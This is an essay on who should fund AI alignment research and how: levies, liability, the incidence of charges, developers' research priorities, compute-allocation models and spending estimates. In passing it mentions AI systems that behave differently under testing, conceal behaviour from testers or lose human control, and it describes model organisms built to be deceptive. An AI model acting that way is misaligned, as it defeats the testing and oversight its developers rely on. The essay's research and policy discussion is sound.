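# Funding AI alignment research in transport, health and finance: who should pay, how and when

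## What alignment research is and why companies underfund it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a machine a goal must make certain it is "the purpose which we really desire". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the modern field to this warning. Hospitals, banks and transport operators now run services on AI systems, so they depend on this research, but few of them pay for it. Whether they should pay, and through what kind of scheme, is mostly a question of economics.

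Safety research includes alignment as well as robustness, security, testing and monitoring. Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, and it can overlap with alignment research. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings that researchers give the word "alignment". In one of them, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning it means making it better at those tasks. A government that subsidised "alignment research" in that sense would largely be paying companies to improve their products.

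### A car, a clinic and a bank

Researchers who build driving software often use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts itself to score higher. People write the rule that sets the score. If the rule deducts too few points for a collision compared with what it gives for a quick arrival, the software will learn to take risks that no passenger would accept, because the rule rewards them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight sanity checks for such rules, applied them to the rules in earlier research and found near-universal flaws. Those rules came from research systems from 2021 and before, so the finding is weak evidence about today's taxi fleets. The checks are still a good example of alignment research because they are simple and useful to anyone who trains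 a driving system.

With diagnostic tools, the problem is often in the testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of medical models that did well on standard tests but gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. It also cites an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on the usual tests as more reliable models did, so a hospital that chose its tool by test score would not have seen the difference.

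Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who can afford the loan, so it trains a credit model to predict who will repay within a year. Some people repay on time by skipping rent or borrowing elsewhere. The model will score them highly, and by the bank's measure it will be correct. Alignment research here means finding the gap between repaying a loan and being able to afford it, and building a test that reveals this gap before customers discover it.

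Some of this work is general research, which applies to AI models in any industry. For example, a method for detecting when a model behaves differently under test than in use would help the taxi fleet, the hospital and the bank. Sector research is about how AI fails in one industry's conditions, such as when a diagnostic tool is used on a patient group that was missing from its training data. General research matters to all three industries because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a few models now underpin applications in health care, finance and other fields, and a fault in one can spread to everything built on it.

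A developer builds and trains an AI model, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own service. (A robotaxi company that trains its own software is both.) Developers are the natural choice for general research, while deployers have access to the patients, borrowers and roads that sector research needs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) roughly models this difference by treating *n* safety-training examples from the developer as being as useful as *n* to the power ρ examples that a deployer collects from its own customers, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are as useful as 100 of the deployer's, but the developer's examples help every deployer at once.

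### The ten-firm problem

A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A published alignment method fits this definition well. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) tests the label by comparing AI safety with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Nobody has much reason to pay for a public good, because they can use it for free if someone else pays.

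Suppose a $10m research project would save each of ten firms $3m in accidents and repairs. Together they would save $30m, for a net gain of $20m. A firm that paid for the project alone would lose $7m. The table shows what happens as more firms share the cost.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | –$7m | $3m |
| 3 | $3.33m | –$0.33m | $3m |
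| 4 | $2.5m | $0.5m | $3m |
| 9 | $1.11m | $1.89m | $3m |
| 10 | $1m | $2m | (none) |

When a company pays for alignment research, most of the benefit spills over to other firms, some of them rivals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI safety research is especially prone to such spillovers. It mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than machinery, and its exploratory work requires a large fixed investment before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

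The same problem can also be described as free riding, which means benefiting from research that others paid for. If all ten firms have agreed to pay, any one of them can drop out while the other nine continue, and gain $3m instead of $2m. Firms can keep gaining this way until only four are left paying. If one of those four left, the project would fail, so each has a reason to stay. Four firms might therefore fund the research voluntarily. But every firm would rather be one of the six that don't pay, and while they wait for each other to volunteer, the research does not happen.

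In Tsoy's model, having one firm do the research and sell it to the rest only partly solves the underfunding. Developers look well placed to sell it, since deployers already pay them for access to their models and should pay more for a safer one. But the developer bargains with each deployer separately over the fee and keeps only part of what its safety work is worth to them, so it may invest less than the industry as a whole would like. As a rough illustration, suppose deployers pay a flat subscription and also do some safety work of their own. If the developer captures half the gain from each bargain, and ρ is again 0.5, the model's formulas imply that it does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for everyone jointly. The deployers would be willing, as a group, to pay for more, but they can't arrange this by negotiating separately.

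The AI industry's reputation is also a shared good. Trout notes that business customers find it hard to judge how safe a particular model is and rely on the industry's reputation instead, so a careless company profits from its competitors' care. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that responsible developers pay for safety work, while less cautious ones can make similar safety claims and spend less.

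### Harm to outsiders, and harm too large to pay for

So far, the ten firms have received all the benefits of the project. In a second case, the project costs $35m, saves the firms $30m and prevents $15m of injuries to people who are neither customers nor shareholders and who will never manage to sue. Society would gain $45m for $35m, but the firms would refuse to fund the project because they would spend $35m to save $30m. An agreement to share the cost would not solve this problem, even if every firm kept to it, because it only prevents free riding.

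Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people outside a sale and the price doesn't reflect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. Companies also have little reason to prevent harms that will surface years later or that nobody can trace to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an extreme case before selling shares to the public. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Shareholders could lose no more than they paid for their shares, so other people would bear the rest of the harm.

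Lawsuits ought to push some of that cost back onto the company, but only up to the value of its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage faces the same penalty as if the damage had been $30,000. In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, and an accident causing a loss *L* happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A company with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *y*, so if it is risk-neutral it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and takes less care.

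Suppose a company with $30m could cause a $100m accident, and $2m of research would cut the chance of one from 10% to 5%. The research is worth $5m to society, but it lowers the company's own expected loss by only $1.5m, so the company declines. This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care pays nothing. Skipping the research would then leave the company with a 10% chance of losing $30m, an expected loss of $3m, which it could avoid by spending $2m. Shavell accordingly found the problem milder under negligence. But a negligence rule helps less with research than with ordinary precautions, because a court can hardly fault a company for lacking a method that nobody has invented.

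Trout tested whether AI companies are judgment-proof in this sense by comparing their mid-2025 finances with a $20bn liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The technology giants could clearly have paid, but many of the startups plausibly could not. Anthropic, then worth about $60bn, was a doubtful case, but a $20bn judgment would now hurt it without ruining it. The company listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). Its prospectus showed $131bn on hand, against commitments of roughly $800bn for computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

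The problem now arises mainly with small companies that build products for a single profession, and with catastrophes whose damage would exceed any company's assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young legal-AI firms that can serve thousands of users at low cost, but whose assets may not cover even a fraction of the damage from one systematic error. A startup selling a triage tool to hospitals would be in much the same position. Shavell (2005) analysed minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as remedies. But Trout doubts that limited assets are the main distortion among the leading developers. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash, because the race for market share influences them more.

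### What companies do pay for

Companies do spend money on safety, and the forum essay *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff move them more than ethics does. Its model is cybersecurity, where expensive breaches created a large commercial industry. This seems right for a good deal of safety research. Trout gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Hallucination slows adoption in high-stakes work such as core banking, so a developer that cured it would win customers, and developers are working on it. Companies also publish safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading companies and universities.

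Tsoy goes further and finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each gains an edge when its system fails less often than its rivals'. This counts against any blanket claim of underfunding, but it depends on the assumption that a deployer's safety work benefits only that deployer. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not count harm to consumers from accidents.

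The profit motive leaves out only some safety research: work whose results rivals can use, work that protects people who are not customers, and work on failures too rare or too distant to affect this year's sales. Companies will fund a better defence against hallucination. Other funders will probably have to pay for a way to verify that a future system is not concealing its behaviour from its testers, or for a study of how diagnostic tools fail in a patient group too small to be a market. Even when failures are visible, fear of embarrassment does not reliably lead companies to fund a solution, since hiding a problem can be cheaper than solving it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, another forum essay, raises the worry that companies will "paper over problems" in ways that produce deceptive systems.

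There is less direct evidence for this pattern than theory. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of studies on safety investment in the AI market and relied on findings from other industries. Trout cites press accounts of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's closure of its team on controlling superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, likens investment in safety roles to a rounding error compared with spending on more powerful systems. All of this evidence suggests that companies underinvest in safety, but none of it measures the shortfall.

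More research would not have prevented every failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them. Getting companies to adopt the methods that a funding scheme pays for therefore takes separate rules or incentives.

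### Levy, pooled fund and mandate

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, and the law reserves the revenue for a stated purpose. A levy of $1m on each of the ten firms would pay for the original $10m project and leave each firm $2m better off. A pooled fund combines money from several payers, raised by a levy or given voluntarily, and a single body chooses which projects to spend it on. A spending mandate requires a company to spend a set amount or share on safety research itself, so the company keeps control of the money and usually chooses the project.

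## Choosing who pays: developers, deployers, customers or taxpayers

Someone has to pay for a levy, a pooled fund or a spending mandate. The candidates are developers, deployers, their customers, insurers, governments and donors. Four questions help to choose between them: who creates the risk, who benefits from the research, who can reduce the risk most cheaply, and who can pay.

### Four tests for a payer

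The argument for charging whoever creates the risk is that people and companies take more risks when they don't bear the cost. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* uses this reasoning to argue that AI developers should pay for harm. Developers create risk when they release a faulty model. Deployers also create risk, for instance when a clinic triages patients with a general chatbot that nobody has tested for that use.

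One argument for charging whoever benefits from safer AI is that it is fair. This approach also spreads the bill widely, because safer AI brings developers more sales, deployers fewer accidents, and passengers and patients fewer injuries.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's economics of accident law to AI. Under Shavell's cost test, liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties could each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party too little reason to do so.

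Research costs far less than a catastrophe could, so ability to pay is less of an obstacle to funding research than to compensating for harm. An essay in Lawfare proposes joint liability among leading developers because a catastrophe could cost more than any one of them owns.

Accident law deals with compensation and prevention, so these ideas need some adjusting to apply to research funding. A fixed contribution to research gives a developer no extra reason to be careful, because it owes the same amount whether or not its models cause harm. The cost test is also more useful for deciding who should do the research than who should fund it. A hospital may be the best place to study a diagnostic tool even if the money comes from elsewhere.

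| Payer | Creates the risk? | Benefits? | Can reduce it cheaply? | Can pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes, through faults in the model | Yes | Yes, for faults that reach every user | The largest easily, startups often not |
| Deployers | Partly, by choosing where and how to use AI | Yes | Yes, for faults particular to their setting | Large banks yes, small clinics no |
| Customers | Rarely | Yes | No | A little each, through prices |
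| Insurers | No | Yes, while claims fall faster than premiums | Indirectly, through the terms of cover | Yes, out of premiums |
| Governments | Only as users of AI | Yes, on behalf of the public | Through rules and grants | Yes |
| Donors | No | No more than anyone else | Through grants | Modest sums |

An insurer gains when research reduces claims, but competition then lowers premiums and passes the gain to policyholders. Policyholders also supply the insurer's money, so a charge on insurers is mostly paid by developers and deployers, in proportion to the cover they buy.

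Governments are the natural funders of work that prevents harm to outsiders. The ten firms in the earlier example refused to spend $35m on a project that would save them $30m and spare other people $15m of injuries. If they had agreed to share the cost and a government had added $6m, the firms would have paid $29m and come out $1m ahead, and the public would have spent $6m to avoid $15m of injuries. A tax credit, such as the 25% credit for AI security research in ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), also splits the cost between companies and the government. The objection to public money is that it can pay for work that profitable companies would have done anyway.

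Donors have no special duty to pay, but they can act before a legislature does and fund work that nobody could sell. For example, Coefficient Giving funded Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey of the field that helps other funders see what is missing.

### The case for and against charging deployers

Developers pass most of the tests, so few people object to charging them something. Deployers are harder to judge.

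The best case for charging deployers is first that they profit from using AI. A bank that replaces loan officers with a credit model keeps the savings. Deployers also know the setting in which a model is used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they customise models for the places where harm occurs. A hospital can see which patients its triage tool sent home and which of them returned by ambulance. Large deployers also have buying power. A hospital chain can refuse to sign a contract until the developer has tested the model on patients like its own, which no individual patient could do.

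The best argument against making deployers pay is that most of them rent access to a model and can neither inspect nor retrain it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI product as a stack of layers and argues that each company should answer for the layers it controls, so owning the finished system does not make a company responsible for the model inside. Some faults are also easier to fix in the model itself, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than hundreds of deployers can with overlapping filters.

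Rules that apply only to deployers can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that raises a product's safety and a deployer that then raises it further. They share the revenue, which grows with the final safety level, and each pays for its own improvement, at a cost that rises with the square of that improvement.

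Suppose a developer and a deployer have equal costs and split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.50. Now a regulator requires the deployer to reach at least 0.49. The developer knows the deployer must comply, so it stops its safety work, and the deployer does all the work to reach 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, the deployer's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. If the regulator instead sets minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer, safety is double what it was without regulation, and both earn more than they did then, at 0.25 each.

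This is a model of safety standards, and a levy would have the same effect only if it paid for work the developer would otherwise have done. There is a real danger of this if deployers' money funds general research.

The argument about control is also weaker for some deployers than for others. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes a growing group that fine-tunes models, that is, trains existing models further for its own purposes. One of its examples is Meditron, a medical model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that when a tool does a single task, its supply chain is short and both developer and deployer can foresee the harms. For example, a lender that commissions a credit-scoring model knows roughly how it could hurt borrowers, while a clinic that subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot knows much less about the harm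 it could do.

Deployers also complain that they would pay twice, once through their own levy and again through the higher prices that developers charge after paying theirs. Whether they are right depends on the incidence of the two levies, meaning who bears the cost once prices have adjusted.

### Who bears the charge after prices adjust

Incidence is the question of who ends up bearing a charge, as opposed to who hands over the money. It depends on elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity that people buy or sell changes when the price changes by 1%. For a charge on each unit sold in a competitive market:

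buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose a government charges AI developers $10 on every $1,000 subscription, with a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5. Buyers bear 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%, of the charge, so the price rises by $8 and developers keep $2 less per subscription. Demand then falls by 0.4% (half of the 0.8% price rise), and so does supply (twice the 0.2% drop in what developers receive). No other split of the $10 keeps supply and demand equal. If the government collected the $10 from buyers instead, developers would have to cut their price by $2, and the outcome would be the same.

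Whichever side of the market has fewer alternatives, buyers or sellers, bears more of the charge. A hospital that has rebuilt its records around one AI system will keep paying when the price goes up. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that put the short-run demand elasticity for language-model use just above 1. With a supply elasticity of 2, buyers would then bear about two-thirds of the charge. Supply may be much less flexible for now, since Anthropic has told investors that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. With a supply elasticity of 0.25, buyers would bear only about a fifth. Their share should grow as developers build more data centres and supply becomes more flexible.

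A handful of developers dominate the market for the strongest models, and companies with that much power over prices may pass on more or less of a charge than the formula predicts. The formula also applies only to charges that grow with use. One example is the token tax, a surcharge on each use of a model, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position* as a remedy for AI's economic harms. A fixed annual fee gives a developer less reason to raise its prices.

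Deployers can pass the charge on as well. If 80% of a $10m levy on developers reaches deployers, and they recover half of that from their customers, developers bear $2m, deployers $4m and customers $4m. A public hospital with a fixed budget has nobody to pass the charge to and would have to cut other spending.

So deployers are right that they would pay part of a levy on developers. A legislature can allow for this by setting deployers' own levy lower, but it cannot ensure by law that developers alone bear the cost.

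### What developers study when they choose

Charging developers and letting them spend the money themselves would be simplest, since they have the researchers and the models, but their record of what they study is a reason to be careful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for safety papers the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept the 80 papers about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorted each into one of 11 topics.

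Of the 80 papers, 69 covered four topics. Thirty-one were on better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Another 19 were on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 10 were on robustness and 9 were on safety evaluations.

Companies leave some research unpublished, so a paper count can mislead. Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked what each company stood to gain from each topic in reputation, in compliance with regulation and in the usefulness of its products. They found three topics that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to have much more reason to pursue later:

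- **Model organisms of misalignment** (1 paper) are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. The work can alarm the public and encourage regulation. It can also create legal trouble, because a company that has demonstrated a danger may look more negligent if the danger later causes harm.
- **Multi-agent safety** (0 papers) concerns harm that arises when AI systems interact. In the 2010 "flash crash", interactions between trading programs contributed to a brief loss of roughly a trillion dollars in stock market value. When several companies' systems are involved it is hard to say whose fault a failure was, so each company has less reason to prevent it.
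- **Safety by design** (2 papers) looks for ways to build AI that are safer from the start, for example with mathematical proofs about how a system will behave. It is slow, speculative work that does little for current products.

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety understates companies' work, since Google DeepMind had done relevant work that fell outside the search. Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms, so a company can act against these incentives. A low count alone did not put a topic on the list. Control, which covers ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, also had no papers, but it was left off because, according to the review, companies could be expected to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked.

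Later evidence on the neglected topics is mixed. Multi-agent safety has gained attention. A companion report on AI agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes multi-agent stability one of its ten principles. But *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, the part of safety by design that studies in theory what goals and agency are, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. These shares cover the whole field, not just companies, and the 2020 figures seem to rest on a few dozen papers, but the shift towards work on current products is large.

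Companies still do safety research. Arb Research listed 21 safety outputs from Anthropic in 2025, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, and noted that at most companies the teams that refine models after their main training do routine alignment work. The problem is which research topics companies choose, and a larger budget under the same managers would probably go to much the same ones.

### Customers or capability research

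Safety research inside a developer also needs computing power (compute), and chips used for it cannot do other work at the same time. Gan uses a model to examine whether a developer should take the extra compute from the share that serves its customers or from capability research.

The model covers one leading developer during an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The developer's compute doubles every six months. At the start, 50% of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan assumes that keeping these shares throughout would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

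Some of the danger accumulates each month that a model of a given capability exists, and some comes with each step up in capability. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by e^(–*S*), so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves that danger. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 – e^(–*H*). In the baseline, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute because, for example, the developer learns from its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

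A regulator chooses the shares to minimize the chance of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Taking compute for alignment research from customers gives them less service now but keeps better models on schedule. Taking it from capability research preserves current service but slows progress. Slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each dangerous stage, but it also lengthens the exposure at each stage. In the baseline, the extra time matters more, so a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

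But slower progress hurts customers later, because it delays both better models and the compute that capability research will release when the takeoff period ends. The harm from the delay in compute depends on how much of it customers can use. The table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of compute into safety research after the regulator has raised the safety share to about 15% at customers' expense.

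| Where the point comes from | Hazard removed | Services lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for extra safety research from customers loses less value than taking it from capability research if customers can use all the compute released when the safety research is complete. If they can use none of it, taking compute from capability research loses less. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% of compute after completion. Above that, customers should supply the compute for the extra safety research, and below it capability research should contribute too. In the model, the value of services grows with the square root of compute.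 Customers hold 35.2% at the point of comparison, so completion raises the value of their service by 64% if their share rises to 95%, and by 13% if it returns to 45%. At the break-even share, the value rises by 34%.

The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. If it is above 100%, capability research is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers can use.

| Change to the baseline | New threshold | Reason |
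|---|---|---|
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Cutting it by a point causes less delay |
| Research speed rises in full proportion to compute | 41.1% | Cutting it causes more delay |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | Extra compute buys little, while extra time still helps |
| Extra service loses value faster (fourth root of compute) | 239.9% | Each further cut hurts customers more |
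| Extra service loses value more slowly (power of ¾) | 42.9% | Cuts hurt customers less |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | They have little compute left to give up |
| Takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Both sources become more expensive |

In the baseline case where customers can use everything, they pay, but capability research pays instead once its share of compute passes 64%. Actual shares fall on both sides of that threshold. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60% in 2025. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which would favour charging capability research. However, that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research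 share could be lower. The demand estimates point the same way, because they suggest that extra service loses value quickly, which pushes the threshold far above 100%. But they measure short-run behaviour, and customers may respond more strongly over several years.

In the baseline, it is best to spend compute on safety early, whoever gives it up. Knowledge gained in the first months reduces all the danger that follows, and customers lose less at that stage because models are weaker and there is less compute to divide. If a constant 14.8% of compute goes to safety, all of it taken from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The best schedule Gan tested that takes compute from customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and drops to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Customers lose the same amount overall, but the probability falls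 to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower. In both cases total hazard falls by about half, and the final probabilities differ only because the starting levels do. Spending early might not be best if safety research became much more productive as AI improved, at least tripling its output over the period.

These are scenario results, not estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. Gan fitted the model to other people's judgments of risk, assumed many of the remaining numbers, and did not model how rival developers would respond. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant safety share that costs customers the same amount leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

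The model contains no prices either, so "customers pay" means that they lose services, and the model doesn't show who bears the cost in money. It is still useful for designing a levy, because a developer that must do more safety research can take the compute from either source unless the rules specify one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires monitoring and audits but, as Gan notes, reserves no compute for safety research.

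### Dividing the bill between developers and industries

One way to apply the four tests is to have developers fund general research and each industry fund research on its own sector, so that each pays for what it can influence. This also answers much of the complaint about paying twice, because the two payments buy different research. Suppose developers owe $100m for general research and pass on 80% of it to customers, and hospitals buy 5% of what developers sell. Hospitals then bear $4m of that levy through higher prices, so a legislature that wanted them to pay $10m in total should set their own levy, for research on medical AI, at $6m.

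The published research supports giving each industry its own budget. Strauss and colleagues searched generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 for words linked to particular risks and settings. Of 1,527 papers from five leading companies (after adjusting for shared authorship), they found only 9 on medical settings and 9 on finance. Of 3,578 papers from six leading universities, 53 were on medical settings and 36 on finance. Keyword searches miss some papers, and they did not count research by hospitals and banks. Still, nothing in the study suggests that developers will study these settings without being paid or required to.

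The part of the plan that covers developers is weaker. If developers pay for general research and also pick the projects, topics such as multi-agent safety and model organisms will stay underfunded, because developers have little reason to choose them. At least part of the developers' contribution should therefore go to projects that somebody else selects.

Sector research needs data as well as money, so developers should have to share their records even where they don't have to fund the research. A hospital knows what happened to its patients, but the developer holds the logs of what the model did and often the reports of earlier failures. Strauss and colleagues argue that developers have reason to keep these records private, since they could reveal faults and invite lawsuits. They propose graded access, in which vetted academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more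 under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Without something similar, an industry could fund a study of its own AI failures and still lack the records needed to explain them.

The line between developers and deployers is blurred too. A robotaxi company that trains its own software would owe both contributions. A hospital group that fine-tunes a model is a developer of the part it changed. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. A funding scheme could follow this precedent and charge companies according to what they do to a model, not what they call themselves. Some failures would still belong to neither side, such as a crash between two fleets whose driving software comes from different developers. A scheme needs to assign these to someone in advance, because otherwise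 each side will wait for the other to pay.

Some sectors cannot raise much money on their own. A levy on small clinics would bring in little and might discourage them from using tools that help their patients. Patient groups too small to attract developers are also too small to fund research. Taxpayers are the most plausible funders in these cases and for long-term work such as safety by design, which the UK government already supports with £59m through its research agency ARIA.

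## Deciding how much to spend

The rate of a charge on developers or hospitals depends on how much research is worth funding. Proposals range from about $10m per company to more than a tenth of everything people consume. Much of the variation in these proposals, and in estimates of current global spending, arises because they measure different things.

### What the world spends now

In early 2025 the policy researcher Philip Fox estimated worldwide spending on alignment at under $400m a year in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025). Fox started from another writer's estimate that donors, companies and universities together spent at most $176m, then added $100m for government AI safety institutes and a generous margin that makes up nearly a third of the total. The estimate covers anything that increases society's control over powerful AI, including defences against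 people who trick models into breaking their rules, so it is closer to a figure for spending on safety research than on alignment alone.

Donors have since passed that total by themselves. The 13 funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566m in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85bn in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025 and should exceed $1bn in 2026, including $352m committed in August.

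| Payer | Best recent figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | $1.85bn expected in 2026 | Research, but also training, events and policy work; some grants appear twice |
| Governments | About $100m a year for safety institutes (early 2025), plus separate research programmes | Testing as well as research |
| Companies | No reliable total | Safety research inside developers, which overlaps with product work |

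The donor figure is uncertain. It includes $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, which said in June that it was finalising more than $130m of grants but had not published a list of them by November. It also includes a $200m target from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, which has taken down the page that gave the target. Without those two amounts, the total is about $1.4bn.

Government funding is split across separate programmes. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, has over £27m, some of it from companies and donors. The UK AI Security Institute also offered up to £4m in small grants for protecting society's systems against AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

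Company spending is the largest unknown. Gan's figure of 5% of compute for safety research is an assumption made in order to run the model. If a developer with a $20bn compute bill spent 5% of it on safety, that would be $1bn, as much as the largest donor gives. The worldwide total could therefore be double the donor figure or more. That would still be small compared with spending on AI as a whole, since a single data-centre project, OpenAI's Stargate, involves pledges of $500bn over four years.

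### Jones's rule

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to work out what the total should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a typical person with income *y* who spends *x* on making extinction by AI less likely and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* – *x*. The probability of extinction is δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life has a value *V*, discounted to the present. They choose *x* to maximise

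*u*(*c*) + (1 – δ(*x*)) × *V*

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit they get from consuming *c*. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other:

*u*′(*c*) = –δ′(*x*) × *V*

The left side is the benefit of consuming one more dollar. The right side is the fall in risk which that dollar would buy, times the value of the life it protects. Dividing both sides by *u*′(*c*) and multiplying by *x*/*c* gives

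*x*/*c* = [–δ′(*x*) × *x* / δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [*V* / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)]

If *s* is the share of income that goes on reducing risk, then *x*/*c* is *s*/(1 – *s*), and the rule in words is

*s*/(1 – *s*) = responsiveness of risk to spending × risk × value of remaining life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10m and the average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so the ratio is about 180. For the risk, Jones takes 1% over two decades. For responsiveness he guesses 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would turn a risk of 1% into one of 0.9999%. Then

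0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and *s* is just under 1.8% of GDP, or roughly $550bn a year for the United States. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached 1.8% again with a responsiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. One guess had gone up tenfold and the other down tenfold, so the match is no evidence for either.

### From 1.8% to 15.8%, and to zero

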